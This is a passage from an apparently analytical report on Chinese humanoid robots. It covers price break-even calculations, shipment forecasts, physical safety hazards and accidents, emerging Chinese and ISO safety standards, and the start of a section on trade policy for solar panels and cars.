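Guotai Securities' break-even price of 160,000 yuan, which MERICS quotes, comes from a simple calculation. If a robot does the work of r people, each costing w yuan a year, and the buyer wants the money back within T years, the most the robot can cost is

P = r × w × T

Guotai set w at 80,000 yuan and T at two years, and r is 1 if the robot fully replaces one worker. Because r depends on output over a whole day, a robot that works at half speed through two shifts also reaches r = 1.

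Yicai Global reported that GGII expects the average price of humanoids taller than 1.6 metres to fall 12.7 percent, from 268,000 yuan in 2026 to 234,000 in 2027. The table shows when prices would reach each break-even point if they kept falling at that rate. The last column instead uses the learning curve to show how much cumulative output would have to grow if each doubling cut the price by 20 percent.

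| Robot's output in workers (r) | Break-even price (yuan) | Year reached at 12.7% a year | Growth in output needed at a 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40,000 | 2040 | 370-fold (8.5 doublings) |
| 0.5 | 80,000 | 2035 | 43-fold (5.4 doublings) |
| 1 | 160,000 | 2030 | 5-fold (2.3 doublings) |
| 2 | 320,000 | Already reached | None |

Turning doublings into dates requires a forecast of output. By GGII's count, Chinese makers will have shipped a total of about 67,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, so the price would reach 160,000 yuan after cumulative shipments of about 330,000 robots and 80,000 yuan after 2.9 million. Morgan Stanley expects annual Chinese shipments to grow from 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030 (Global Times, *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*, 2026). At that growth rate, the price would reach 160,000 yuan in early 2029 and,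 if the rate held after 2030, 80,000 yuan in late 2032.

Yole Group, a market research firm, is more cautious about the next few years. It expects about 136,000 shipments worldwide in 2030 and over 2 million in 2035 (Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Humanoid Robots 2025*). Its forecast gives the dates 2030 and 2035, the same as extending GGII's price cut does.

The assumed 20 percent learning rate may be too high. GGII's price forecast for 2027 and Morgan Stanley's growth rate together imply a learning rate of only about 11 percent. At the 9.2 percent that Barwick and colleagues estimated for car batteries, output would have to grow 40-fold to bring the price down to 160,000 yuan. Even on Morgan Stanley's growth path, that would take until 2032 instead of 2029.

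Using shipment forecasts this way is also circular. Output grows quickly only if robots sell, and factories buy robots only once the robots pay for themselves, which in turn depends on output growing. Governments solved this problem for solar by subsidizing buyers until panels were cheap enough to sell without subsidies.

### Why software matters more than price

Better software could do more than any of these price cuts. Raising a robot's output from half a worker's to a full worker's doubles the break-even price and brings the date forward by about five years. At a 20 percent learning rate, makers would have to increase cumulative production almost ninefold to get the same benefit from experience alone. A robot that did the work of two people, for instance by matching a human worker's output over two shifts, would already pay for itself at today's price.

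Estimates of r vary widely between tasks:

- In June 2026 the head of Aitu, a sewing technology company, put its garment robot at 20 to 30 percent of a worker's efficiency, Qianjiang Evening News (2026) reported.
- UBTech's founder says humanoids are half as efficient as people.
- On a line for seat-belt parts, a robot called the G2 cut the time for tapping a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). That is up to 40 percent more output per hour.

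At r = 1.4, the break-even price is about 223,000 yuan, close to GGII's price for a large humanoid in 2027, so humanoids may soon be worth using for some narrow jobs. But ordinary industrial robots also do well at tapping holes in identical parts, and a humanoid has to be a better choice than they are. Its main advantage is that it could switch between tasks, but today's software does that poorly.

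Makers' payback claims need checking against this formula. Aitu told Xinhua in July that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. If the robot still did a quarter of a worker's output, it would save 20,000 yuan a year per shift. To pay for itself in 18 months, it could then cost at most 30,000 yuan if it worked one shift a day, or 90,000 if it worked three. The claim could be right if the robot is cheap, wages are much higher than Guotai assumed, or efficiency improved a lot in six weeks.

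The formula also leaves out supervision and repairs. Suppose one person looks after five half-speed robots. Each robot then saves 40,000 yuan in wages but adds 16,000 yuan in supervision, and the break-even price drops from 80,000 yuan to 48,000. Any repair bill would lower it further. Because failures add to both costs, reducing them can be worth as much as making the robots faster.

In their payback chart, Du and Isayama assumed that a robot would be twice as efficient as a worker, which is four times the efficiency that UBTech's founder reports. They concluded that factory use could become economically viable between 2024 and 2027. Drives & Controls' *Mercedes and BMW explore using humanoid robots* reported Goldman's view that two-year paybacks could come as soon as 2025 or 2026. The efficiency assumption alone could explain most of that optimism.

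A government could also subsidise the purchase of humanoids. In 2026 a large humanoid costs 188,000 yuan more than a robot working at half speed is worth to a factory. Covering the difference for 100,000 robots would cost 18.8 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, which is small compared with the $45.3 billion that CSIS estimated China spent on electric cars in 2023. But the subsidy would mainly increase shipments. Firms never finished some of the buses China subsidised, and some cars sat idle, so subsidised sales can be a poor measure of use.

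### When the price is below the cost

Prices can also mislead because GGII expects the price war to continue in 2027, and firms can sell below cost only as long as investors or governments cover the loss. If the weaker firms then fail, the survivors can raise prices, which would delay the break-even date again.

Bank of America estimated that the parts of a typical humanoid would cost about $35,000 at the end of 2025, even with mostly Chinese components, according to Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*. That is about 234,000 yuan, the price GGII expects for a large humanoid in 2027. Unless parts get cheaper by then, that price would leave nothing for assembly, software or repairs.

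The bank expects parts to cost $13,000 to $17,000 by 2030–2035, or roughly 87,000 to 114,000 yuan. A half-speed robot priced at 80,000 yuan would still sell for less than its parts cost. The 2035 date in the table therefore depends on parts becoming cheaper than the bank expects, or on manufacturers selling at a loss for years.

Other published forecasts also have prices falling more slowly. The consultancy Roland Berger, in *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), forecasts that a full-size robot will cost $20,000 to $30,000 (134,000 to 200,000 yuan) in 2035, around the break-even price for a robot as productive as a person. The research firm IDTechEx expects an average price of about $37,000 (247,000 yuan) in 2030, according to ITWeb, though that average may cover a different mix of models from GGII's.

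Not every maker sells at a loss. Unitree's gross margin of about 50 percent means its prices comfortably cover the cost of making its mostly smaller robots. For companies without Unitree's sales, current prices reflect how much money they have raised more than what a humanoid costs to make.

### A shakeout in 2027

Zheng Liyang of GGII expects the industry's first major reorganisation in 2027, and he expects more than 15 percent of humanoid companies to close or be bought within three years.

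The timing fits the earlier sectors. The scale implies that at least 5 percent of firms will disappear each year, close to the pace in shipbuilding after 2009. Electric-car makers disappeared faster, at about 17 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, though many of the 500 registered firms had never sold a car.

Humanoid makers could fail faster than shipyards did. A shipyard has docks and thousands of workers that a city wants to keep, while many robot start-ups have little more than an engineering team and a small assembly line. They also depend on new money from venture investors, who can stop funding them more quickly than a local government can close a factory. But cities have bought stakes in many of these companies and may be reluctant to write them off.

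A shakeout need not slow the spread of robots. Solar installations worldwide kept growing after the industry's crash of 2011 to 2013. Five companies already ship most of the world's humanoids, so most of the others could close without much effect on supply. A slump in confidence is the greater danger, because it could cut off the data centres, rental businesses and start-ups that now buy robots.

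### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasters have underestimated humanoid shipments. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 in 2030. Omdia counted 13,000 for 2025, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT tops the global humanoid robot shipments ranking* (2026), and most estimates for 2026 are above 50,000. In May 2025 the research firm Interact Analysis forecast just over 40,000 humanoids by 2032 (The Robot Report's *Despite the hype, Interact Analysis expects humanoid adoption to remain slow* (2025)), a level the industry seems to have reached six years early.

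Morgan Stanley began 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 Chinese shipments for the year and had raised it to 50,000 by June. By contrast, GGII's April 2025 forecast of 12,400 sales worldwide that year, republished in Tallman Robotics' *By 2035, The Global Market Size Of Humanoid Robots* (2025), was only a little low, and GGII has since had to cut its forecast for 2026.

Forecasts of when robots would pay for themselves have instead been too optimistic. Goldman had expected viable factory use between 2024 and 2027. According to a December 2026 summary on the finance portal Eastmoney (2026), the bank expects testing in industry and commerce from 2027 to 2029 and large-scale commercial use to take off between 2030 and 2035. The two milestones differ somewhat, but the expected date has slipped by several years in less than three years.

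Goldman raised its shipment forecasts while pushing back that date. In August 2026 it expected 76,000 humanoids worldwide in 2027 and 502,000 in 2032, according to Li Jia of the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Within weeks, another Goldman analyst, Eric Sheridan, had raised the 2030 forecast from 256,000 to 890,000 and the 2035 forecast from 1.4 million to 6.5 million, Long Yue (2026) reported on the same site. The number of robots in use had barely changed in that time, so the revision mostly shows how much such forecasts depend on the analyst's assumptions. Goldman discloses that it does business with companies it covers.

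The table lists the main current forecasts of annual shipments. Interact Analysis's figure covers only robots for practical work, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Forecaster | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Yole Group | 136,000 | Over 2 million |
| GGII | 340,000 | Over 5 million |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | 446,000 | – |
| IDC | Over 510,000 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 890,000 | 6.5 million |
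| Omdia | – | 2.6 million |
| Interact Analysis (practical work only) | – | Over 700,000 |

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) bases its forecast on better hardware, more valuable uses and leasing. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) sets stricter conditions. It expects the commercial turning point only after 2032, and only if robots work reliably without help, pay for themselves and face clearer regulation. An earlier Interact Analysis forecast was too cautious, but it was about how many robots companies would make and sell. The latest one is about how many will do useful work, and optimistic forecasts of that have been less accurate than cautious ones.

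### Another car industry, or a bubble

The strongest reasons to expect humanoids to follow the path of Chinese cars are on the supply side. MERICS points out that Chinese carmakers also started behind a leading Western company, Tesla, and used state support to make cheap vehicles before they became good at making advanced ones. Humanoid makers use many of the same suppliers as carmakers. Labour is also getting scarcer in some industries. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace.

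Some large customers have made similarly large plans. Jack Technology, a sewing machine maker, ordered 2,000 humanoids, and BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own in its factories in 2026, according to Qianjiang Evening News. BYD's plan alone would equal a third of GGII's estimate of world shipments for the year. But BYD may not carry it out, and shipment counts may not include robots that a company builds for itself.

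Software is improving too. In September 2026 the American company Figure tested its robots on household tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Gains like this could raise r much faster than a learning curve lowers cost, but a robot that fails 44 percent of the time still needs someone close by.

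The case for a bubble starts with the shortage of independent buyers. Interact Analysis found that only about 10 percent of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investments or ties between suppliers and customers. It forecasts that China will account for over 65 percent of practical demand in 2035, still driven by government investment, subsidies and purchases by state-owned firms (Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035* (2026)).

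Training data may be the tightest limit. Li Jia reported that most companies Goldman spoke to in May 2026 expected humanoids to reach commercial scale in 2027 to 2029, once the industry had collected tens of millions of hours of high-quality data. IDC says China has so far accumulated tens of thousands of hours. A training centre in Cixi, in Zhejiang province, expects its 40 robots to produce a little over 90 hours of effective training a day. At that rate, one such centre would need about 300 years to collect 10 million hours, and a hundred centres would need about three years.

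Which of the two views is right depends mainly on how much robots must practice on real machines. If they can learn mostly from videos of people, simulations and general AI models, as Figure's results suggest they partly can, the shortage of robot data will matter less and the comparison with cars will be more plausible. If they need millions of hours of real practice, most robots will stay in shows and laboratories even as hardware gets cheaper.

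The evidence so far suggests that the supply of robots has followed the same pattern as cars and solar panels, only faster, while their use for useful work is developing more like that of high-precision robots and advanced chips, where progress depended on know-how and money helped slowly. Lou, whose company sells the robots, expects makers to spend 2026 to 2028 testing them on single processes and to start using them for several tasks between 2028 and 2030.

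### Ranges for 2027 and 2030

Any forecast range has to start from an uncertain base because estimates of current shipments differ. For the first half of 2026, IDC's figures imply about 24,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide (TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026)), while an industry committee counts over 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

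The ranges below use GGII's count, which puts global humanoid shipments at almost 60,000 in 2026. Shipments would be about twice as high by the committee's count.

Electric cars and solar power give two reference points for humanoid shipments in 2030. Chinese production of electric cars grew about 165-fold in its first six years, from a couple of thousand to 330,000. If annual humanoid shipments grew as fast from their 2024 level of 2,600, they would reach about 430,000 in 2030. The world's solar capacity doubled every two years from 2004 to 2019. If the total number of humanoids shipped grew at that pace, annual shipments would be about 95,000 in 2030. Solar was a more mature industry, so its pace is a sensible low case.

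Useful deployment also depends on the share of robots sold for practical work and the share of those that stay in use. In the first half of 2026, 13 percent of humanoids went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, while shows, research and data collection took more than 60 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 percent (TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026)), but "commercial" can include a robot used to greet shoppers. In the Chinese audit of 35,500 subsidised electric vehicles, about 55 percent were idle or barely driven.

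| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments in 2030 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| Total shipped, 2027–2030 | 330,000 | 720,000 | 1.4 million |
| Share sold for practical work | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Share of those in regular use at the end of 2030 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Humanoids doing regular useful work | 17,000 | 90,000 | 390,000 |

The low case assumes that the share of robots doing practical work stays at the level Interact Analysis found in 2025. The high case requires software that makes robots worth keeping after a trial. There is perhaps an 80 percent chance that shipments in 2030 will be between 100,000 and 700,000, and about the same chance that the number of working robots will be between 17,000 and 390,000. These odds are judgements, since no past sector started with a product this unready.

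A reasonable range for 2027 is 50,000 to 120,000 shipments, with 5,000 to 25,000 humanoids in regular useful work by the end of the year. The bottom of the shipment range allows for a small drop, because Chinese solar installations fell by more than 40 percent in the two years after the government cut subsidies in 2018.

Even in the middle case for 2030, humanoids would be a small part of factory automation. Chinese factories already had more than 2 million industrial robots at work in 2024, over twenty times the number of humanoids in that case.

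## What the record predicts about testing and safety

Factories usually bolt industrial robots to the floor and keep people out of their reach, but humanoids walk around, often in front of crowds. More than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, and theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures relayed by HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

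### How a humanoid can hurt someone

The emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm in place. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a test cell where the emergency stop leaves the power on while the robot brings itself to a halt, because a walking robot would fall without power. Existing safety standards fit the equipment that detects a person and decides to stop the robot, but they only partly fit the robot's own response, since no machinery standard covers how a legged machine stops.

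The energy released in a fall is roughly

E = m × g × h

where m is the robot's mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and h is the height of its centre of mass. Unitree's G1 weighs about 32 kg and is about 1.3 metres tall. With its centre of mass at half that height, a fall releases about 200 joules. A 70 kg robot the size of an adult would release about 600.

In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid that it designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*, 2026). Kneeling leaves it less far to fall and should help it keep still.

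Strong joints are a second hazard. The average force of a blow is

F = m × v² / 2d

where m is the moving mass, v its speed and d the distance over which it stops. If 3 kg of leg moving at 5 metres per second stops within 5 centimetres, the force averages 750 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share space with workers, allows 110 newtons of steady pressure on the abdomen and twice that for a brief contact. Those limits are for adults, and many spectators at robot shows are children.

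Control software is harder to test than joints. Many humanoids balance using a neural network trained in simulation, and engineers can't list in advance every situation the network will encounter. In 2025 a Unitree H1 thrashed while hanging from a hoist in an American workshop, and its owner blamed a controller the team had switched on while the robot's feet were off the ground.

If a robot runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Ten robots running day and night could show in under two weeks that they fail dangerously less than once in 1,000 hours. But safety controls on industrial robots usually have to fail less than once in a million hours, and showing that would take the same ten robots 34 years. A major software update would restart the count. The practical alternative is a separate, simpler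 safety system that limits speed and force regardless of what the neural network commands.

The battery and the network connection are two further hazards. A lithium-ion pack can burn, and the mandatory fire test for electric cars does not apply to robots. Makers update robots over the internet, and operators steer some remotely. In 2025 security researchers published flaws in several Unitree models, including one that could let a person nearby take control of a robot through its wireless set-up. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

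*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety. Fewer covered cybersecurity, and research was slow to reflect changes in the main safety standards.

### Accidents in 2026

The best-known accident of the year happened at a public show in Xinjiang. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that a G1 in a clown wig hit a child in the stomach with a spinning kick. The child collapsed but was not seriously injured. A Polish report, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), describes the kick as accidental and says it happened during a martial arts display.

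Engineers reportedly said the robot had worked as intended. If so, the fault was letting children stand within reach of a machine programmed to kick, and no software test would have caught it. A rope two metres outside the performance area probably would have prevented the injury.

In August a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*). On 22 October Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a conference in Hangzhou (Global Times, 2026, *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*). Unitree, which says the robot is for security and rescue work, had released a video the day before of the H2-X kicking in a car door and lifting the front of a vehicle. Unitree's shares rose 20 percent the day after the accident.

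Nobody publishes a reliable injury rate for humanoids. Calculating one would require a full count of injuries and of the hours robots spend near people. Most known cases became public because someone filmed them, so factory accidents and less dramatic injuries, such as crushed fingers, are less likely to be known than spectacular accidents at shows. The small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that the robots are safe.

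### Standards for getting robots to work

Officials began writing humanoid standards before most of these accidents. The national government approved work on the first ones in April 2025 (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development*, 2025). That November, MIIT proposed a 65-person committee to guide the rest, including university researchers and executives from Huawei and XPeng (TechNode, *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee*, 2025).

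MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026), dated December 2025, shows how much influence the industry has over standards. A ministry official chairs the committee, but four of the five deputy chairs come from organisations that develop humanoids. They include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, the two best-known makers. These people understand the machines better than most officials do, but their companies would have to pay for expensive tests.

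MIIT's plan for setting up the committee gave priority to standards for perception and decision-making, working ability, component interfaces and simulation. It put safety and ethics in a later group, for preliminary research.

In February 2026 the committee released a first list of 52 standards and a framework of six areas, the last of which is safety and ethics. More than 120 institutes, companies and users took part, according to *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. MIIT's August draft raised the goal to at least 100 standards by 2028 and called for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them, Xinhua reported.

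Much of this work is meant to give buyers confidence. In June MIIT proposed a standard for humanoids that inspect electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30 percent of the inspection points. Xinhua called the lack of standards a bottleneck to large-scale use of humanoids there. A standard written to help sales can still improve safety, but it will probably cover what the robot can do first.

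The market regulator approved the first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. All six are recommended, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026), so makers don't have to follow them. Five cover technical requirements, and the sixth covers simulated testing. Unitree, UBTech and Xiaomi's robot business helped write the one on perception, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

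E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the part on movement, explained some of the figures to Beijing Daily in November:

| What the standards cover | Figure |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | at most 0.5 metres per second (advice) |
| Walking speed on flat ground, without a load | able to reach at least 1 metre per second |
| Updates on the robot's own posture | at least 200 a second |
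| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | at most 20 milliseconds |
| Success in picking up rigid objects with one arm | at least 90 percent |
| Success with soft or fragile objects | at least 85 percent |
| Weight the robot can move | at least 15 kg (advice) |

Only the first figure, a limit on walking speed, is mainly about safety. Beijing Daily calls it a red line, but it is advice within a voluntary standard. The limit also addresses a smaller danger than falling. A G1 walking at 0.5 metres per second carries 4 joules of energy, about a fiftieth of what it releases when it falls over. The limit does not slow a kick either.

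Neither E's account nor the regulator's summary, as reported by the state broadcaster CCTV, mentions a limit on contact force, a fall test or a maximum stopping distance, though the standards may still contain them. E described the figures as a minimum, which the drafters set after consulting large makers, start-ups and users. A minimum of 90 percent is low for useful work, since a robot that only just met it would drop or miss 240 objects in a shift of 2,400 attempts.

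Some gaps may close soon. China has begun drafting national standards for testing humanoids, according to Securities Times, and has put a general standard for teleoperated robots out for public comment.

### Nine binding standards

On 30 November 2026 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for robot research. They call for ways to let a person intervene and to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation when necessary (Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026)). In Xinhua's summary, the guidelines do not cover how to shut down a robot standing on two legs.

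Two days later, MIIT proposed plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, including ones on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. Its *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments on the plans from 3 to 9 December.

Xinhua described only the ethical design standard in detail. A robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact and offer a single control that turns off its emotional mode. Makers could not design it to encourage emotional dependence. They would also have to give each robot a code that nobody can alter, and data stored on scrapped robots would have to be permanently destroyed.

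These rules suit robots that care for children or elderly people, and few humanoids do that yet. Limits on force, falls and stopping would belong in the mechanical standard. The ministry is still asking whether to start the projects, so their content could change a lot. Its notice does not mention compulsory certification, and the planned extension of the CR mark to humanoids would be voluntary.

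### The international rules

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are also voluntary, but many buyers and regulators rely on them. Three ISO standards cover different kinds of robot. The European Union has a law on machinery.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (revised) | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Published February 2025 |
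| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 13482 (revision) | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft, unpublished in mid-2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Binding, due to apply from 20 January 2027 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). But ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, as the ISO proposal for a new standard pointed out. The existing standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482 excludes industrial sites, so none of the three fully covers a humanoid in a factory.

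ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill that gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, except those whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A second part, on how to integrate these robots into a workplace, has yet to come. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to adopt the first part in Europe that began in January 2026.

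A show robot like the one in Xinjiang would be outside this standard because the public was present. The nearest fit is the revised ISO 13482, which considers physical contact between people and robots (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*). The final draft was registered for approval in July 2025, according to a standards catalogue, and had still not been approved in mid-2026. ISO has also started on requirements common to industrial and service robots, but these were only a working draft in April 2026 (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*).

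The EU regulation is the only one of the four with legal force. It requires makers to protect safety-related software against tampering. It also requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions if their behaviour is "self-evolving". Lawyers may disagree about whether this covers a neural network that stops learning before sale, as most robot controllers do. The regulation applies only to machines sold in the EU, so it protects people at a show in China only if makers build every robot to the same design.

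### Why testing may still fall short

China's earlier campaigns give two reasons to worry about testing, and both already apply to humanoid and embodied AI. Officials set targets that rewarded quantity, and price wars pushed firms to cut spending on things buyers could not see.

The June deployment drive aims to have humanoids in regular use by the end of 2026, three months before even the voluntary standards take effect. In the drive's planning template, local officials and state-owned firms enter how many robots they will have deployed by November. The sample entry is a robot that plugs high-voltage test leads into battery packs. It must recognise parts with 98 percent accuracy, place the connector to within half a millimetre, finish in 15 seconds and succeed 99 percent of the time. The template has no column for accidents or safety tests.

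A robot doing that job would spare a worker the risk of electric arcs, so rapid deployment can make some workplaces safer. This benefit depends on the robot working alone, because a worker who has to step in every hour is again exposed to high voltage.

The price war is likely to affect what makers test. During the solar glut, panels became more powerful but their glass broke more often, because customers measured power. Under the national standards, humanoid buyers will soon be able to compare robots' walking speed, grasping success and lifting strength, but not how they fall. Makers short of money will probably spend what they have on improving the published figures.

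However, officials have started setting safety standards much earlier than in previous campaigns. China subsidised electric cars for almost twelve years before its first mandatory safety standards for them took effect. MIIT proposed binding standards for humanoids less than two years after embodied AI became a national priority, and before any reported death. E told Beijing Daily that this was deliberate, saying that older industries usually added standards after mass production began, but this time the authorities wanted leading companies and institutes to offer guidance from the start.

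Safety rules that start early are not always strict. Officials launched the CR mark for industrial robots within three years of the first national guidelines, but it remained optional. They made the battery fire test mandatory only once most of the firms they surveyed could pass it. If that pattern holds, the first humanoid rules will cover wiring, sharp edges, warning labels and emergency stops, which good manufacturers can already handle. Rules on falling will take longer because engineers have not agreed on how a legged robot should stop.

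The first six standards took 18 months from approval to publication and will come into force nearly six months after that. The driver assistance standard will have taken about three years from the start of work to taking effect. At that pace, if MIIT's projects get approval in early 2027, the first binding humanoid standards would take effect between early 2029 and 2030. In the middle case of the shipment forecast, makers would ship about 220,000 humanoids in 2027 and 2028 alone. New standards usually apply to new products, so most of those robots would probably never have to comply.

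A serious accident could easily come first. In the same middle case, the humanoids shipped so far would add up to roughly 340,000 robot-years over 2027 and 2028, or 170,000 if half of them sit idle. American researchers counted 41 workers killed in robot-related accidents from 1992 to 2017, when the country had somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 industrial robots in use on average. That is about one death per 100,000 robot-years. If humanoids seriously injured people at that rate, the expected number over the two years would be 1.7, and the chance of at least one would be

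1 − e^(−1.7) ≈ 82%

At a tenth of that rate, the chance would be about 16 percent. Humanoids are lighter than most factory robots, which is a reason to expect a lower rate, but people stand closer to them, and "serious injury" covers more than deaths. A chance of around two in three seems reasonable.

After the fatal train and car crashes, Chinese authorities issued interim orders within a month. If someone died at a robot show, they could probably stop similar shows as quickly. But an injury inside a factory might never become public.

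There is perhaps an 80 percent chance that at least one of the nine proposed standards will bind new robots by the end of 2030, but only about an even chance that a binding rule will by then set a measurable limit on how a humanoid stops or falls. The record of rules following deaths should be a weaker guide here than it was for cars, mainly because drafting has already begun.

### Tests that buyers could demand now

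Buyers and local officials do not have to wait for the national standards. Laboratories could run all of the tests below with existing equipment.

| Hazard | Test | Available benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to stop | Press the emergency stop while the robot walks with a full load, and measure the time and distance until it is stable | Stopping functions in ISO 10218 |
| Falling | Push the robot, cut its power and disable one joint, and record how far away it lands | None, so the buyer must set a safe distance |
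| Blows and pinching | Have its arms and legs hit a force sensor at the highest speed the software allows | Body-part limits in ISO/TS 15066 |
| Lost sensors or connection | Cover the cameras and cut the network in the middle of a task | None, but the robot should reach a stable position without help |
| Battery fire | Overheat one cell in the pack | Fire test for electric-car batteries |
| Remote takeover | Pay an outside team to attack the robot and its update system | EU rules on tampering |

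Testing a robot by cutting its network connection is like testing the Wenzhou signalling unit by pulling its fuse, and costs as little. The falling test is the most expensive because it destroys robots. Ten G1s would cost 850,000 yuan, or about 0.05 percent of Unitree's 2025 revenue. The same amount would be about 18 percent of annual revenue for a maker that sells 40 mid-size robots a year at 115,000 yuan each. Requiring the falling test would therefore push small makers out of the market faster, which may be acceptable to officials worried about overcrowding.

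Beijing already has a scheme that could enforce these tests. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology pays up to 500,000 yuan for the first use of a new robot, and the maker must supply a report from an accredited outside laboratory. The maker and the user may not own more than 20 percent of each other or have the same controlling owner, which rules out many customers with close ties to the maker. The laboratory checks the performance figures in the city's product catalogue, so the city could add limits on stopping and contact force by changing only the catalogue. State-owned firms could ask for the same report before they buy robots for the June drive.

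The laboratory should choose the robots itself from ordinary production, because a maker could otherwise send its best-adjusted machine.

Police already have to approve public events that expect 1,000 people or more, and could require a barrier around performing robots. Smaller events like weddings and shop openings wouldn't need that approval, so rental companies and their insurers would have to insist on a barrier.

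Cities could also start to collect the missing injury figures. In June 2026 Beijing launched a platform that gives each humanoid an identity and tracks it from production to recycling (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). If makers also had to use it to report operating hours and every injury, regulators could calculate each model's injury rate.

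## What the record predicts about international competition

When Chinese factories make more than they can sell at home, they export the surplus. Foreign governments have usually responded with tariffs a year or two after prices collapsed. By then, many of the companies they hoped to protect were already failing, and Chinese firms could move production to countries the tariffs did not cover.

Governments have acted earlier on robots. The United States barred new foreign-made humanoids in July 2026, before Chinese ones had reached its factories in significant numbers. China announced export licences for some legged robots four months later.

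### Solar panels and cars

In 2012 the United States imposed duties of roughly 24 to 36 percent on the main Chinese exporters of solar cells. Some exporters then fitted Taiwanese cells into panels assembled in China. Washington closed that route in 2015, and Chinese firms built plants in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia. In 2025 the United States put duties on solar imports from those countries too, as high as 3,521 percent for some Cambodian producers, and buyers turned to Indonesia and Laos.

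Few of the protected firms survived. Q-Cells of Germany, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, became insolvent in 2012, and the South Korean group Hanwha bought it. SolarWorld, which led the complaints in Europe and America, failed in 2017. The European Union agreed a minimum price with Chinese exporters in 2013 but dropped it in 2018 because cheaper panels would help it meet its renewable energy goals. American panel production grew strongly only after 2022, when the government began paying manufacturers for each panel they made.

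Governments moved faster on electric cars. In September 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese models from 25 to 100 percent, although hardly any were on sale there. A month later the EU added duties of 7.8 to 35.3 percent, depending on the manufacturer, to its usual 10 percent. Chinese carmakers responded by shipping more plug-in hybrids, which the EU duties did not cover, and by building factories in Europe. Chinese brands' share of European car sales rose from 2.7 percent in the first half of 2024 to 5.1 percent a year later.

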